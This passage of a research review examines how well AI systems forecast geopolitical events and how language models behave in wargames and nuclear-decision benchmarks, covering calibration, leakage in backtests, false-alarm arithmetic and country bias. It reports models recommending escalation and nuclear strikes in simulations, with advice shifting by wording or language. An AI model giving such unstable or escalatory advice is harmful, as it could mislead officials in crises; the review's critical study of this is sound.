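| National security officials (Friedman) | 63,130 | Strong overconfidence |

These studies measured different things. The Canadian forecasts came from finished reports, while Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions from intuition, mostly about current facts such as whether NATO spends more on defence than the rest of the world combined. If a survey contains many surprising facts, almost anyone will look overconfident. The Canadian result may also partly reflect how researchers converted words into numbers. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) again found underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that used terms such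 as "likely". If an accurate analyst writes "almost certain" to mean 97%, but the researchers count it as 90%, the analyst will look too cautious.

Readers' own opinions can also distort the scores. Stastny and Lehner compared intelligence reports with an internal prediction market by having people estimate the probability each report implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a critique, pointed out that these estimates closely matched the readers' own opinions. The comparison may therefore have measured the readers' accuracy as much as that of the reports.

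A government needs a record of its analysts' accuracy to know whether AI would improve on them. But Mandel and Irwin (2021) noted in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy and so cannot know which biases they have.

### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

AI forecasters have improved quickly. In mid-2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested models on 464 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The best models seemed to beat the site's human crowd but did significantly worse than expert forecasters.

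The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that asks only about future events. Its market questions come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as a probability. Its dataset questions come from regularly updated databases, including ACLED, which records political violence. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters.

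The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, it would still trail them by at least the observed gap about 41% of the time by chance. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results are consistent with either equal skill or a modest human lead.

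The superforecasters in this comparison last took part in 2024, and their score rests on 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions, according to *The copier line*, a reanalysis of the benchmark's data. Current AI systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this adjustment in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. It also reports a complaint that many questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement.

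Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the adjustment does seem to matter. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) put the superforecasters' score on market questions at about 0.039, against 0.059 for the best AI system. By August, the superforecasters' published result corresponded to about 0.060, although they had made no new forecasts. Some of their old questions may have been settled, or the adjustment may have changed. The apparent human lead in the spring was larger than the gap between people and AI a few months later.

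Metaculus has a cleaner comparison, because people and AI systems forecast the same questions during the same season. It combines the forecasts of the ten best bots into one team forecast and those of ten professional forecasters into another, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability they gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate. If the professionals gave the outcome 80% and the bots gave it 70%, the bots would score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13.

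| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculated that the summer difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported in August that a bot was leading a separate contest, the Metaculus Cup, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. He works with a company that makes such systems, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

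Most of these systems supplement a chatbot with news searches, repeated runs and rules for combining the answers. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems. An official who asks a chatbot a question should therefore expect slightly less accuracy than a tournament winner would achieve.

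Markets are also an imperfect standard. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that prices for political events on the large prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket tend to be too close to 50%. A model could beat such a market on politics partly by giving probabilities further from 50%, even with no more information than the bettors had.

### Why old questions are poor evidence

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so many researchers backtest models by asking them to forecast past events as if the outcomes were still unknown. The results can be misleading, because a model asked in 2026 whether Russia would invade Ukraine in 2022 was trained on thousands of accounts of the invasion, and telling it to ignore them doesn't reliably work.

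Even a vague memory helps a great deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed this with a simple formula. Call the forecast a model would make without any leaked knowledge H, and let Y be the outcome, 1 or 0. If leaked knowledge moves the model a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, its forecast becomes

(1 − w)H + wY.

If memory of the outcome moves a forecast a fraction w of the way toward what happened, the forecast's error is multiplied by 1 − w and its Brier score by (1 − w)². Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would have given an invasion a 20% chance, and the invasion happened. Its score would be 0.8², or 0.64. If partial memory moves the forecast to 60%, the score falls to 0.4², or 0.16. This drop is three quarters of the improvement that perfect memory would bring. The distortion is greatest for events that surprised forecasters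 at the time and that the training text covered thoroughly, as is usually true of surprise attacks.

A common check for leaked answers compares a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie applied a version of it to five leading models, using only events that came after their training, and it still suggested leakage in four of them. Those models did better on the older questions because they knew more about the period just before their training ended. Using better methods, such as comparing a model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers, they found no significant leakage at the dates they tested in five models that had looked suspicious. So a backtest can be sound, but a good score alone doesn't show that it is.

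Date-limited web searches can also reveal the answers to forecasting questions. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes and set Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a strong clue from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. One question, from November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but now listed launches through 2023, and a 2016 article with a link in the margin to news of a December 2023 launch.

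El Lahib and colleagues then gave pages to a language model and had it forecast 93 questions for which such an answer was available. Its Brier score was about 0.11 with the pages that contained strong clues or answers, which would make it look like a good forecaster, but 0.24 with clean pages, which is barely better than always answering 50%.

A search engine's ranking may reveal what happened later, even if every page with later information is removed. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "October 7" among pages from before 2022. The top results included articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date had no special connection with it until Hamas attacked Israel in 2023.

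The safe test is to record forecasts before the outcome occurs, as ForecastBench and Metaculus do. The next best is to use web pages saved at the time.

### Forecasting wars and leaders' decisions

The tournament scores combine geopolitics with many other subjects. Metaculus gives questions about Tesla's deliveries and a possible OpenAI share listing as typical of its spring contest. A system could therefore match the professionals overall and still be worse at judging whether a government will attack.

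*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* tests models on a task closer to a crisis analyst's work. The researchers picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, in the first days of the US and Israeli war with Iran. They gave each model news from before each moment and asked 42 questions, such as whether Iran would retaliate or try to disrupt shipping. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals and decisions involving several governments.

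At the first moment, the day before the strikes on Iran, the models had to weigh an enormous American military build-up against reports of progress in talks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that President Trump could not withdraw a deployment of that size without losing credibility. Slantchev similarly argues that moving troops can tie a leader's hands. GPT-5.4 gave more weight to the talks and judged that Trump wanted leverage more than war. Gemini 3.1 Flash described the build-up as preparation for a real campaign when the researchers asked about strikes, but as pressure for a deal when they asked about diplomacy.

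Claude's reading fits what happened the next day, but one correct call doesn't show that Claude is better than GPT-5.4 at judging resolve. GPT-5.4's view may have been a reasonable reading of mixed evidence. The researchers also chose which moments to ask about after learning which events had mattered, so the questions may have hinted at escalation.

The models may also have received later news. In an answer for 28 February, Claude discussed the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Iran's supreme leader, which the study's timeline puts on 3 March. The researchers sorted the articles they downloaded by publication time, so an article updated after publication could explain this, as could a mistake in the dates.

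Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o a narrower question about 22 countries: would deaths from armed conflict in the next 30 days exceed 130% of their recent level? The models received only the country's name and the dates. Llama answered yes in all 210 cases from seven countries that get little English-language coverage relative to their level of violence, including Myanmar and South Sudan, and was right about a quarter of the time. GPT-4o answered no in all 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

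Nemkova concludes that the models put countries into categories instead of forecasting. But a model that knows nothing about the month in question has no way to pick out five escalations among 120 cases, and always answering no is right 96% of the time. The statistical formula that Nemkova compared with the models had the advantage of recent figures on deaths. It caught all five escalations, with about 17 false alarms.

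In a second test, Nemkova told the models how many violent events had occurred in each of the previous three months. Both did worse in most countries, although GPT-4o caught three of the five escalations it had missed before. These are old models, and the best current systems search for news themselves. The study still shows why average accuracy can mislead, since GPT-4o was 96% accurate in those four countries in the first test without ever predicting an escalation.

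### Does a model's confidence match its accuracy?

Language models used on their own, outside a forecasting system, have tended to be overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested leading models on Kalshi questions about events that took place after their training. According to the summary in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), the models were systematically overconfident on 300 questions. Most would also have scored better by giving every question the base rate (the overall share of events that happened) as its probability.

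The best forecasting systems can't be nearly that bad. Under the Metaculus scoring rule, a team that gives the actual outcome a 1% chance when its opponents give it 50% loses about 391 points on that question. Bots that made many such errors could not have scored within a point of the professionals. But the scores are averaged over many subjects, so the systems could still be overconfident about wars, where there are fewer outcomes to learn from.

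On the Brier score, where lower is better, the average of several forecasts always does at least as well as the individual forecasts do on average, and the gain grows with their disagreement. Suppose one model gives an invasion a 90% chance, another gives it 50%, and no invasion happens. Their scores are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, while their average forecast of 70% scores 0.49. If both models had said 90%, averaging would have gained nothing. Averaging one model's repeated answers to the same question therefore removes some random variation but leaves any mistake the model makes every time.

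The Metaculus results show the same limits. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, while a team of the top ten scored −0.3. An agency would probably get better forecasts by combining a few good systems with different methods than by combining every available model.

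Training can help as well. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* cites a 2024 study by Danny Halawi and colleagues, who trained a system that searched for news and was calibrated almost as well as human crowds. Two minutes of training also significantly reduced overconfidence among the officials in Friedman's study. A government could also correct the numbers itself. If events that a model rates at 90% happen 60% of the time, an analyst can read "90%" as 60%. That only works if the pattern holds for the question at hand, and a record of forecasting elections and share prices may not apply to an invasion.

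Models also have to revise their forecasts as news comes in. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites a 2025 study, EvolveCast, which found that models' revisions were usually too small and often inconsistent. Sobotka and colleagues found similarly slow updating in matrix games.

Answering "I don't know" to a factual question is a separate skill from forecasting. It matters when an analyst asks a model for the range of a missile or the date of a speech, because a model that lacks the answer may make one up.

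But it is weak evidence of how well a model would judge intent. A model that doesn't know a missile's range should admit it, because the range is a fact that somebody knows. An adversary, however, may not yet have decided whether to attack. Refusing to make a forecast for that reason is useless, and the right response to the uncertainty is a moderate probability. A model that never invents a fact could still give every threat a 90% chance of being sincere.

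### When attacks are rare

Even an accurate warning system raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose that 2% of border crises end in an attack. A model gives a warning in 90% of the crises that lead to one, and also in 10% of those that don't. In 1,000 crises:

- 20 end in an attack, and the model warns of 18 of them.
- 980 end without one, and the model gives a false alarm in 98 of them.

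Of the model's 116 warnings, 18 (about 16%) are right. For half to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to below 2%, with no more attacks missed.

The warnings are still useful. Each one raises the chance of attack from 2% to 16%, and when the model gives no warning, the chance falls to about 0.2%. How a government should respond to a 16% chance depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It would be sensible to send a reconnaissance plane or call the other side's leader. A pre-emptive strike would hit a state that had no plan to attack about five times out of six. The danger grows if officials take a warning to mean that an attack is 90% likely, because they confuse the share of attacks the model detects with the share of its warnings that are right.

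The 90% figure would also be hard to verify. Twenty attacks is a large sample for international crises, but a system that detected 18 of 20 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Nemkova's formula detected all five escalations in the four heavily covered countries, which is compatible with a true detection rate below 50%.

Developers can make matters worse while improving the average score. In its standard instructions, Metaculus reminds its own bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for most questions, but the same reasoning misled the CIA's analysts about Cuba in 1962.

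### What event forecasts leave untested

Two models may both give a 30% chance that Arden will send more troops to the border, one based on a judgment that Arden fears an attack and the other on a judgment that Arden is preparing one. Both forecasts will get the same score whatever happens, although the two judgments call for opposite responses.

Researchers could partly separate these explanations by asking what Arden would do under different conditions. If it is acting from fear, it should be more likely to withdraw its troops when Belmark withdraws its own. Predicting this requires a conditional forecast, which estimates the probability of one event if another happens. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual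 improvement and thought current systems were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test.

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a government that wants to know what its own policy would cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Arden is firm. A firm Arden would fight 80% of the time if Belmark sent troops into the small country, and a weak Arden 10% of the time. Belmark has good spies, so it would send troops only 10% of the time against a firm Arden but 60% of the time against a weak one. Now an outside forecaster estimates the chance that Arden will fight if Belmark sends troops. Most of the cases in which Belmark sends them are cases in which Arden is weak, so the correct answer is

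(0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.20.

If Belmark's leader reads this 20% as the risk of sending troops and sends them without consulting the spies, the real risk is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45%. The forecast was right for the cases in which Belmark would normally send troops, but the leader needed to know what sending them would cause.

Researchers can't settle such questions from history, because they can't rerun a crisis with a different policy. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on many times. They can then measure the decision's effect and compare it with an AI system's forecast. This could show whether the system can distinguish the effect of a decision from that of the circumstances that led to it. But a real forecast would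 depend on facts about a particular government that the game can't provide, such as how firm Arden really is.

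## Do a model's judgements change with the wording, the objective or the country?

The moves that language models recommend in a crisis often change when someone rewords the question, asks it in another language or repeats it, even though the evidence is the same. There is less evidence on whether their judgements of an opponent's intent are equally unstable, because most studies measured only what the models chose or recommended.

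A model's recommendation depends on both its estimate of the opponent and its view of which risks are worth taking. Two models could both put the chance that Arden will fight at 30%, yet one could advise Belmark to send its troops and the other could advise against it. So if a new wording changes a model's advice, its estimate of the opponent may not have changed.

### Early wargames with language models

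Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. In each game, one model ran all the countries, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from disarmament to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks, even in games that began without an attack. Nuclear strikes were rare or absent except with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, where about 7% of actions were nuclear. However, the games were never quite neutral, because the descriptions gave some countries the aim of overturning the world order and others that of preserving it.

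*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three GPT models with 214 national security experts in a wargame. The experts formed 48 teams that advised an American president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan, and the models simulated teams playing the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9.

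The models' choices did not differ significantly between teams of "strict pacifists" and teams of "aggressive sociopaths". But these descriptions applied to the simulated Americans, not to their Chinese opponents, so the result does not show that models ignore an adversary's character. In the second half of the game, some teams faced a China that sought to escalate and others a China that wanted to keep the status quo. This difference changed the choices of the experts and of all three models. The game described China's stance, though, which made the task easier than inferring intent from ambiguous moves.

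The result for pacifists and sociopaths matters more when officials ask a model to imitate a foreign leader. If a model gives much the same answers whatever character it is told to play, it will do a poor job of imitating an unusually cautious or reckless leader.

The models also became more aggressive in some ways when given the president's objectives, even though one of these was to avoid escalation. Lamparth and colleagues ran the game with and without his three priorities, which were, in order, to protect American troops, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less likely to hold fire unless fired upon. The models may have given most weight to the first priority.

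Small changes to the setup can also reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral version of Rivera's game with a small model from the French company Mistral. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, from 1 to almost 0 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Separately, they changed what the model was told to write before acting. Asking it to think about de-escalation cut the score by 57%, while asking it to balance its goals against the risk of provoking others cut it by 28%.

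Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security were premature. Their results suggest that the escalation in the original game was not a fixed property of the models. But they tested only one small model, with ten runs for each change, and measured whether its advice became milder, not whether it became more accurate. A reminder to consider de-escalation would probably make the advice milder even when the opponent was an aggressor who would exploit restraint. If fewer than 50 extra words can make a model's advice much milder, other words can presumably make it harsher, perhaps without the official who wrote them noticing.

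### One nuclear question, five answers

In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, which gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. In about half, which concerned escalation, the model advised one of nine nuclear-armed states and chose between not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers put every version of every question to each model five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected about 380,000 answers.

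The five answers were identical for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, giving five identical answers to 72% of prompts, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least, at 25%. Shuffling the options probably explains little of this variation, because models chose each position on the list about equally often. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shrivastava and colleagues that found similar instability in written answers: decisions changed when a military crisis was reworded, or when the same prompt was just run again.

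On its own, the 43% figure could come from fairly consistent models. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time would give five identical answers to only 44% of prompts (0.85^5). But it would also give at least four identical answers to about 84% of prompts, and the actual figure was 67%, so the models must have been close to evenly divided on some prompts. An official who asked one of these questions once would get a firm recommendation that the next run might reverse. Asking many times and reporting the split would show how divided the answers were.

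However, repeating a prompt would not show whether the majority answer was sensible. Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers. DeepSeek chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons far more often than most models, but 78% of those answers came from prompts on which its five runs disagreed about whether to do so.

### Which state is the model advising?

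Jensen and colleagues also put different countries into otherwise identical scenarios. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% when advising Pakistan and 10% when advising the United States. France ranked close to Russia, and China ranked just below the United Kingdom, so the ranking did not divide Western states from the rest.

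Jensen and colleagues reasonably do not call these differences bias. A country's name carries information about its forces and doctrine. Pakistan openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. The models cited China's promise in a quarter of the answers about China that the researchers reviewed by hand. An adviser who gave Pakistan and China identical advice would be ignoring relevant evidence. But the benchmark has no correct answers, so nobody can tell whether 31% is too high for North Korea.

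*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), an earlier study led by Jensen, seems to show the opposite. It tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios, and Elbaum and Panter report that the models acted most aggressively as the United States or the United Kingdom. The two findings may be compatible, because a state with powerful conventional forces can act aggressively without nuclear threats, and the 31% and 10% figures count only nuclear options. The two studies also tested different models. An analyst could not treat either ranking as a general measure of how hostile models judge a country to be.

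Jensen and colleagues also added two sentences to some prompts, one saying that the situation endangered the state's survival and one raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This significantly increased nuclear choices for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and the Chinese model GLM-4.7. The addition changed the situation as well as the wording, and a threat to a state's survival is a good reason to expect it to take greater risks. It is therefore unclear whether the five models that showed no significant change were suitably steady or failed to account for an important change. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the test cannot separate the effect of higher stakes from the effect of suggesting a strike.

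The scenarios about acquiring nuclear weapons show why recommendations make poor forecasts. Models advised countries that have had the means or motive to build a bomb, such as Iran, South Korea and South Africa. Every model recommended against it in at least 99% of its answers. That may be good advice, but South Africa did build nuclear weapons. An analyst who treated the answers as predictions would conclude that governments almost never seek the bomb.

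### The same game in four languages

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a board game. Alpha had nuclear weapons and its rival Beta had none, so a strike would win the game with no risk of retaliation. In the prompt, Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or morality. Touchent ran the game 30 times for each model in English, Japanese, French and Brazilian Portuguese, with Alpha losing, level or far ahead.

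For six of the models, the table shows the share of runs in which each one launched even though Alpha was far ahead and would have won anyway.

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
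| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro launched far less often in Japanese. When the two sides were level, Sonnet's launch rate fell from 93% in English to 17% in Japanese. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini Flash, launched in most runs in every language. Other languages did not reliably reduce launches. Gemini Pro launched about half the time in English but every time in French and Portuguese.

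Touchent then tested whether the language of the prompt or the language of the reasoning mattered more. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, it launched in 80% of runs when reasoning in English and 7% when reasoning in Japanese. The reasoning language therefore had the larger effect. Translation errors can't fully explain that effect, because both English-prompt conditions used the same description of the game.

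Without the instruction to reason in English, Sonnet launched in only 40% of English runs. Adding that instruction alone more than doubled the launch rate, even though it seems to require only careful analysis in the language already in use.

Touchent's explanation is that Japanese text about nuclear weapons puts more emphasis on victims. Sonnet's Japanese answers often mentioned moral duty and civilian deaths. In the English runs with Alpha far ahead, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs whose reasoning contained moral language, compared with 11 of the other 17. Touchent takes this as a sign that the moral language was part of the reasoning and not a justification added afterwards. But the prompt asked for the action before the reasoning, so a model that followed the format wrote down its choice before the visible moral argument. It may have reasoned privately beforehand, which Touchent could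 not observe.

The game required no judgement about Beta's intentions, since Beta could do nothing to stop or answer a strike. It shows that language can change a model's advice even when the opponent stays the same. A study in *Nature* by Hannah Waight and colleagues, which League and Dawson cite, found that models gave more favourable answers about the government of a country with tight press control, such as China or Russia, when people asked in that country's language. An analyst who asks about Moscow's aims in Russian may get an answer closer to Moscow's own account than one who asks in English.

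### Predicting votes in the Security Council

United Nations records allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare how a model portrays a state with what the state did. In *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2025) used records of the Security Council, where five permanent members can each veto a resolution. They asked four models which of two members was more irresponsible. The models named Russia and the United States most often, and France and the United Kingdom least. But when the models voted as the American representative on draft resolutions that had failed, most were more supportive than the United States had been. The same models could therefore judge a country harshly in one test and portray it favourably in another. Models with stronger reasoning showed less bias, and giving models relevant documents and having them review their own answers also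 reduced it.

Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, scored four models' errors in predicting countries' votes on 66 failed drafts. A model scored +1 if it predicted a yes when the country had voted no, −1 for the opposite mistake, and half a point either way for mistakes involving abstentions. The models' totals ranged from +16 to +24.5 for the United States and from +13 to +21 for France and the United Kingdom. For Russia, three models scored between −5 and +2, while GPT-4o-mini scored −30. Opposite errors cancel out, so a model with a total near zero may still have predicted Russia's votes badly.

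A general tendency to vote yes may explain some of the apparent generosity to Western states. *UNSC-Bench* (Nangia, Gokrani and Lazzaroni) tested 26 models and found that, without an assigned country, they voted yes at high rates and matched none of the permanent members. A model with this tendency would seem too generous to any country that often votes no. An official relying on it would also misread the intent of an ally that planned a veto.

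In another test from the 2026 study, the researchers took about 650 resolutions that had passed, told the models that one permanent member had vetoed each of them, and asked which member. The table shows how each model's answers were split among the members.

| Model | Russia | United States | China | France or UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 89% | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 11% | 18% | 2% |
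| Qwen3 30B | 54% | 32% | 12% | 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37% | 60% | 2% | 2% |

Choi and colleagues count it as bias when a model blames a country for one of these imaginary vetoes, because no country had voted against the resolutions. But the question forced the models to name someone, and Russia is a reasonable guess because it has used its veto more often than any other permanent member in recent years. To show bias, the researchers would need to compare the models' guesses with each country's share of real vetoes on similar subjects. On that comparison, Mistral's 89% might still be too high, and GPT-4o-mini might name the United States too often. The four models are also small or old, so the results may not apply to the best current ones.

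### How a lean distorts a reading of intent

A model's bias for or against a country can change its starting estimate or how it weighs each new piece of evidence. Biased weighing can do more damage, because the error grows with every report.

Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that Arden is planning an attack. Arden then holds a military exercise, gives a hostile speech and moves some aircraft. Each act is 1.5 times as likely from a state planning an attack as from one that is not, and the acts are independent. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/9 × 1.5³, or 0.375, which is a probability of 27%. A model biased against Arden might treat each act as three times as likely from a state planning an attack. Its odds would rise to 1/9 × 3³, or 3, which is a probability of 75%. A model biased towards Arden might treat each act as equally likely in both cases and stay at 10%.

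All three models received the same reports, and each could produce a plausible explanation of its answer. If Belmark mobilises because of the 75% estimate, Arden may mobilise too, starting the kind of spiral Jervis described. A bias in Arden's favour could leave Belmark unprepared for a real attack.

An analyst could test a model for country bias by giving it the same dossier under different country names, and once with invented names. A difference in its judgements would not prove bias, since a country's real history is also evidence, but the analyst could then ask which facts about the country justified the difference and check them. So far, researchers have mostly changed the country that the model advises or plays, but changing the country it judges would test more directly how it assesses intent.

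### Why do models escalate in simulations?

Researchers disagree about why language models choose force in wargames. Panda and Reddie suspect that the training text is the cause, because the best-known works on nuclear strategy analyse threats, commitment and resolve, while little has been written about how to end a limited nuclear war or accept defeat. Rivera and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation in 2024 but said it still needed testing.

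Panda and Reddie also argue that governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. Officials express their doubts in private, and those records rarely become available for training. A model trained on the public statements might therefore judge too many nuclear threats to be credible. This effect is plausible, but nobody has measured it. In Payne's nuclear crises, Gemini did overestimate its opponents' aggression, but GPT-5.2 underestimated it.

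Training text also can't be the whole explanation. The eight models in the nuclear benchmark presumably learned from much of the same literature, yet their rates of choosing a nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Later training may account for part of the gap, but its effect is disputed too. Payne supposes that training on human ratings can encourage escalation, and Panda and Reddie find this reasonable. But GPT-4-Base, which had no such training, was by far the most willing to use nuclear weapons in Rivera's games.

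League and Dawson think the cause may lie in the game. They had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a crisis over a disputed border. In the first version, the players set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third version, Red was told to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

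They ran each version only a few times, which they say is not enough to settle the cause. Their game also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Players could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu, and in the first two versions they had no assigned goal. The menu may matter less than the goal. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions, models chose it in only 12 of 64 escalation answers, and reviewers could match most of the alternatives the models proposed to an option already on the list. But those were single questions, and a menu might have more influence over a long game.

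The other wargames fit League and Dawson's suggestion loosely. Rivera's countries had conflicting goals, and Touchent's prompt required a win. But a player that must settle a dispute on its own terms has good reason to take more risks, so a change in its moves is not a sign of poor judgement. None of these experiments tested whether Red's new objective also led the model to think that Blue was weaker or more likely to give in, which would be a fault if nothing about Blue had changed.

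### Can models stand in for people?

The answer matters to governments that want to rehearse a crisis against an AI opponent. In one such exercise, NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), ChatGPT played Russia against a team of fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. NSI instructed ChatGPT on how to weigh Russia's aims against the risk of escalation. The officers therefore faced an opponent shaped by NSI's view of Russia as well as by ChatGPT, so beating it would not show that they understood the real Russia.

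Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever replace human experts in professional wargames. Cohen argues that players' grudges, personal preferences and forgetfulness make a game more like a real conflict, in which the leaders are also human. A model could misrepresent a human opponent because it remembers far more than any official does. Panda and Reddie also want people to remain the players, and would use models to build scenarios and help players think through an adversary's likely responses.

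League and Dawson reply that human players are hard to study too. Their backgrounds vary, their moods change, and few organisations can afford to run the same game more than several times. Researchers can run a game between models hundreds of times in a few hours, changing one detail at a time. League and Dawson also expect future decision-makers to work with AI, which would make the models' behaviour worth studying in its own right.

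The researchers accept that repetition cannot remove a model's bias if it affects every game. In their own Napoleonic games, for example, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to its opponent, and more runs would only have made the invasion look more certain. Detecting such an error requires an outside standard, such as human players or an opponent whose strategy the researchers know.

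### An experiment that could separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose a few hundred games with one fixed version of one model and one scenario. The games would vary whether players choose moves from a menu or write their own, and whether they are assigned a goal or set one themselves. With 300 games divided equally among the four combinations, each would have 75, enough to estimate a nuclear-use rate near 50% to within about 11 percentage points. If nuclear use rose only when players were assigned a goal, whether or not they had a menu, the assigned goal would be the likely cause.

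Studies should also vary the kind of goal they assign. Players in League and Dawson's third game were told to settle a dispute on their own terms, which amounts to telling them to win, so the game cannot show whether other kinds of goal would have had the same effect. Another group of players could be told to reach a settlement that both sides accept.

To test the role of training text, researchers would have to change it. They could train one copy of an open-weight model further on writings about coercion, another on equally long writings about restraint and ending wars, and a third on unrelated text, then have all three play the same games. If the copies played differently when given the same goal, the training text would matter. The text and the goal could also both matter, if a hostile goal led to nuclear war mainly in the copy trained on coercion.

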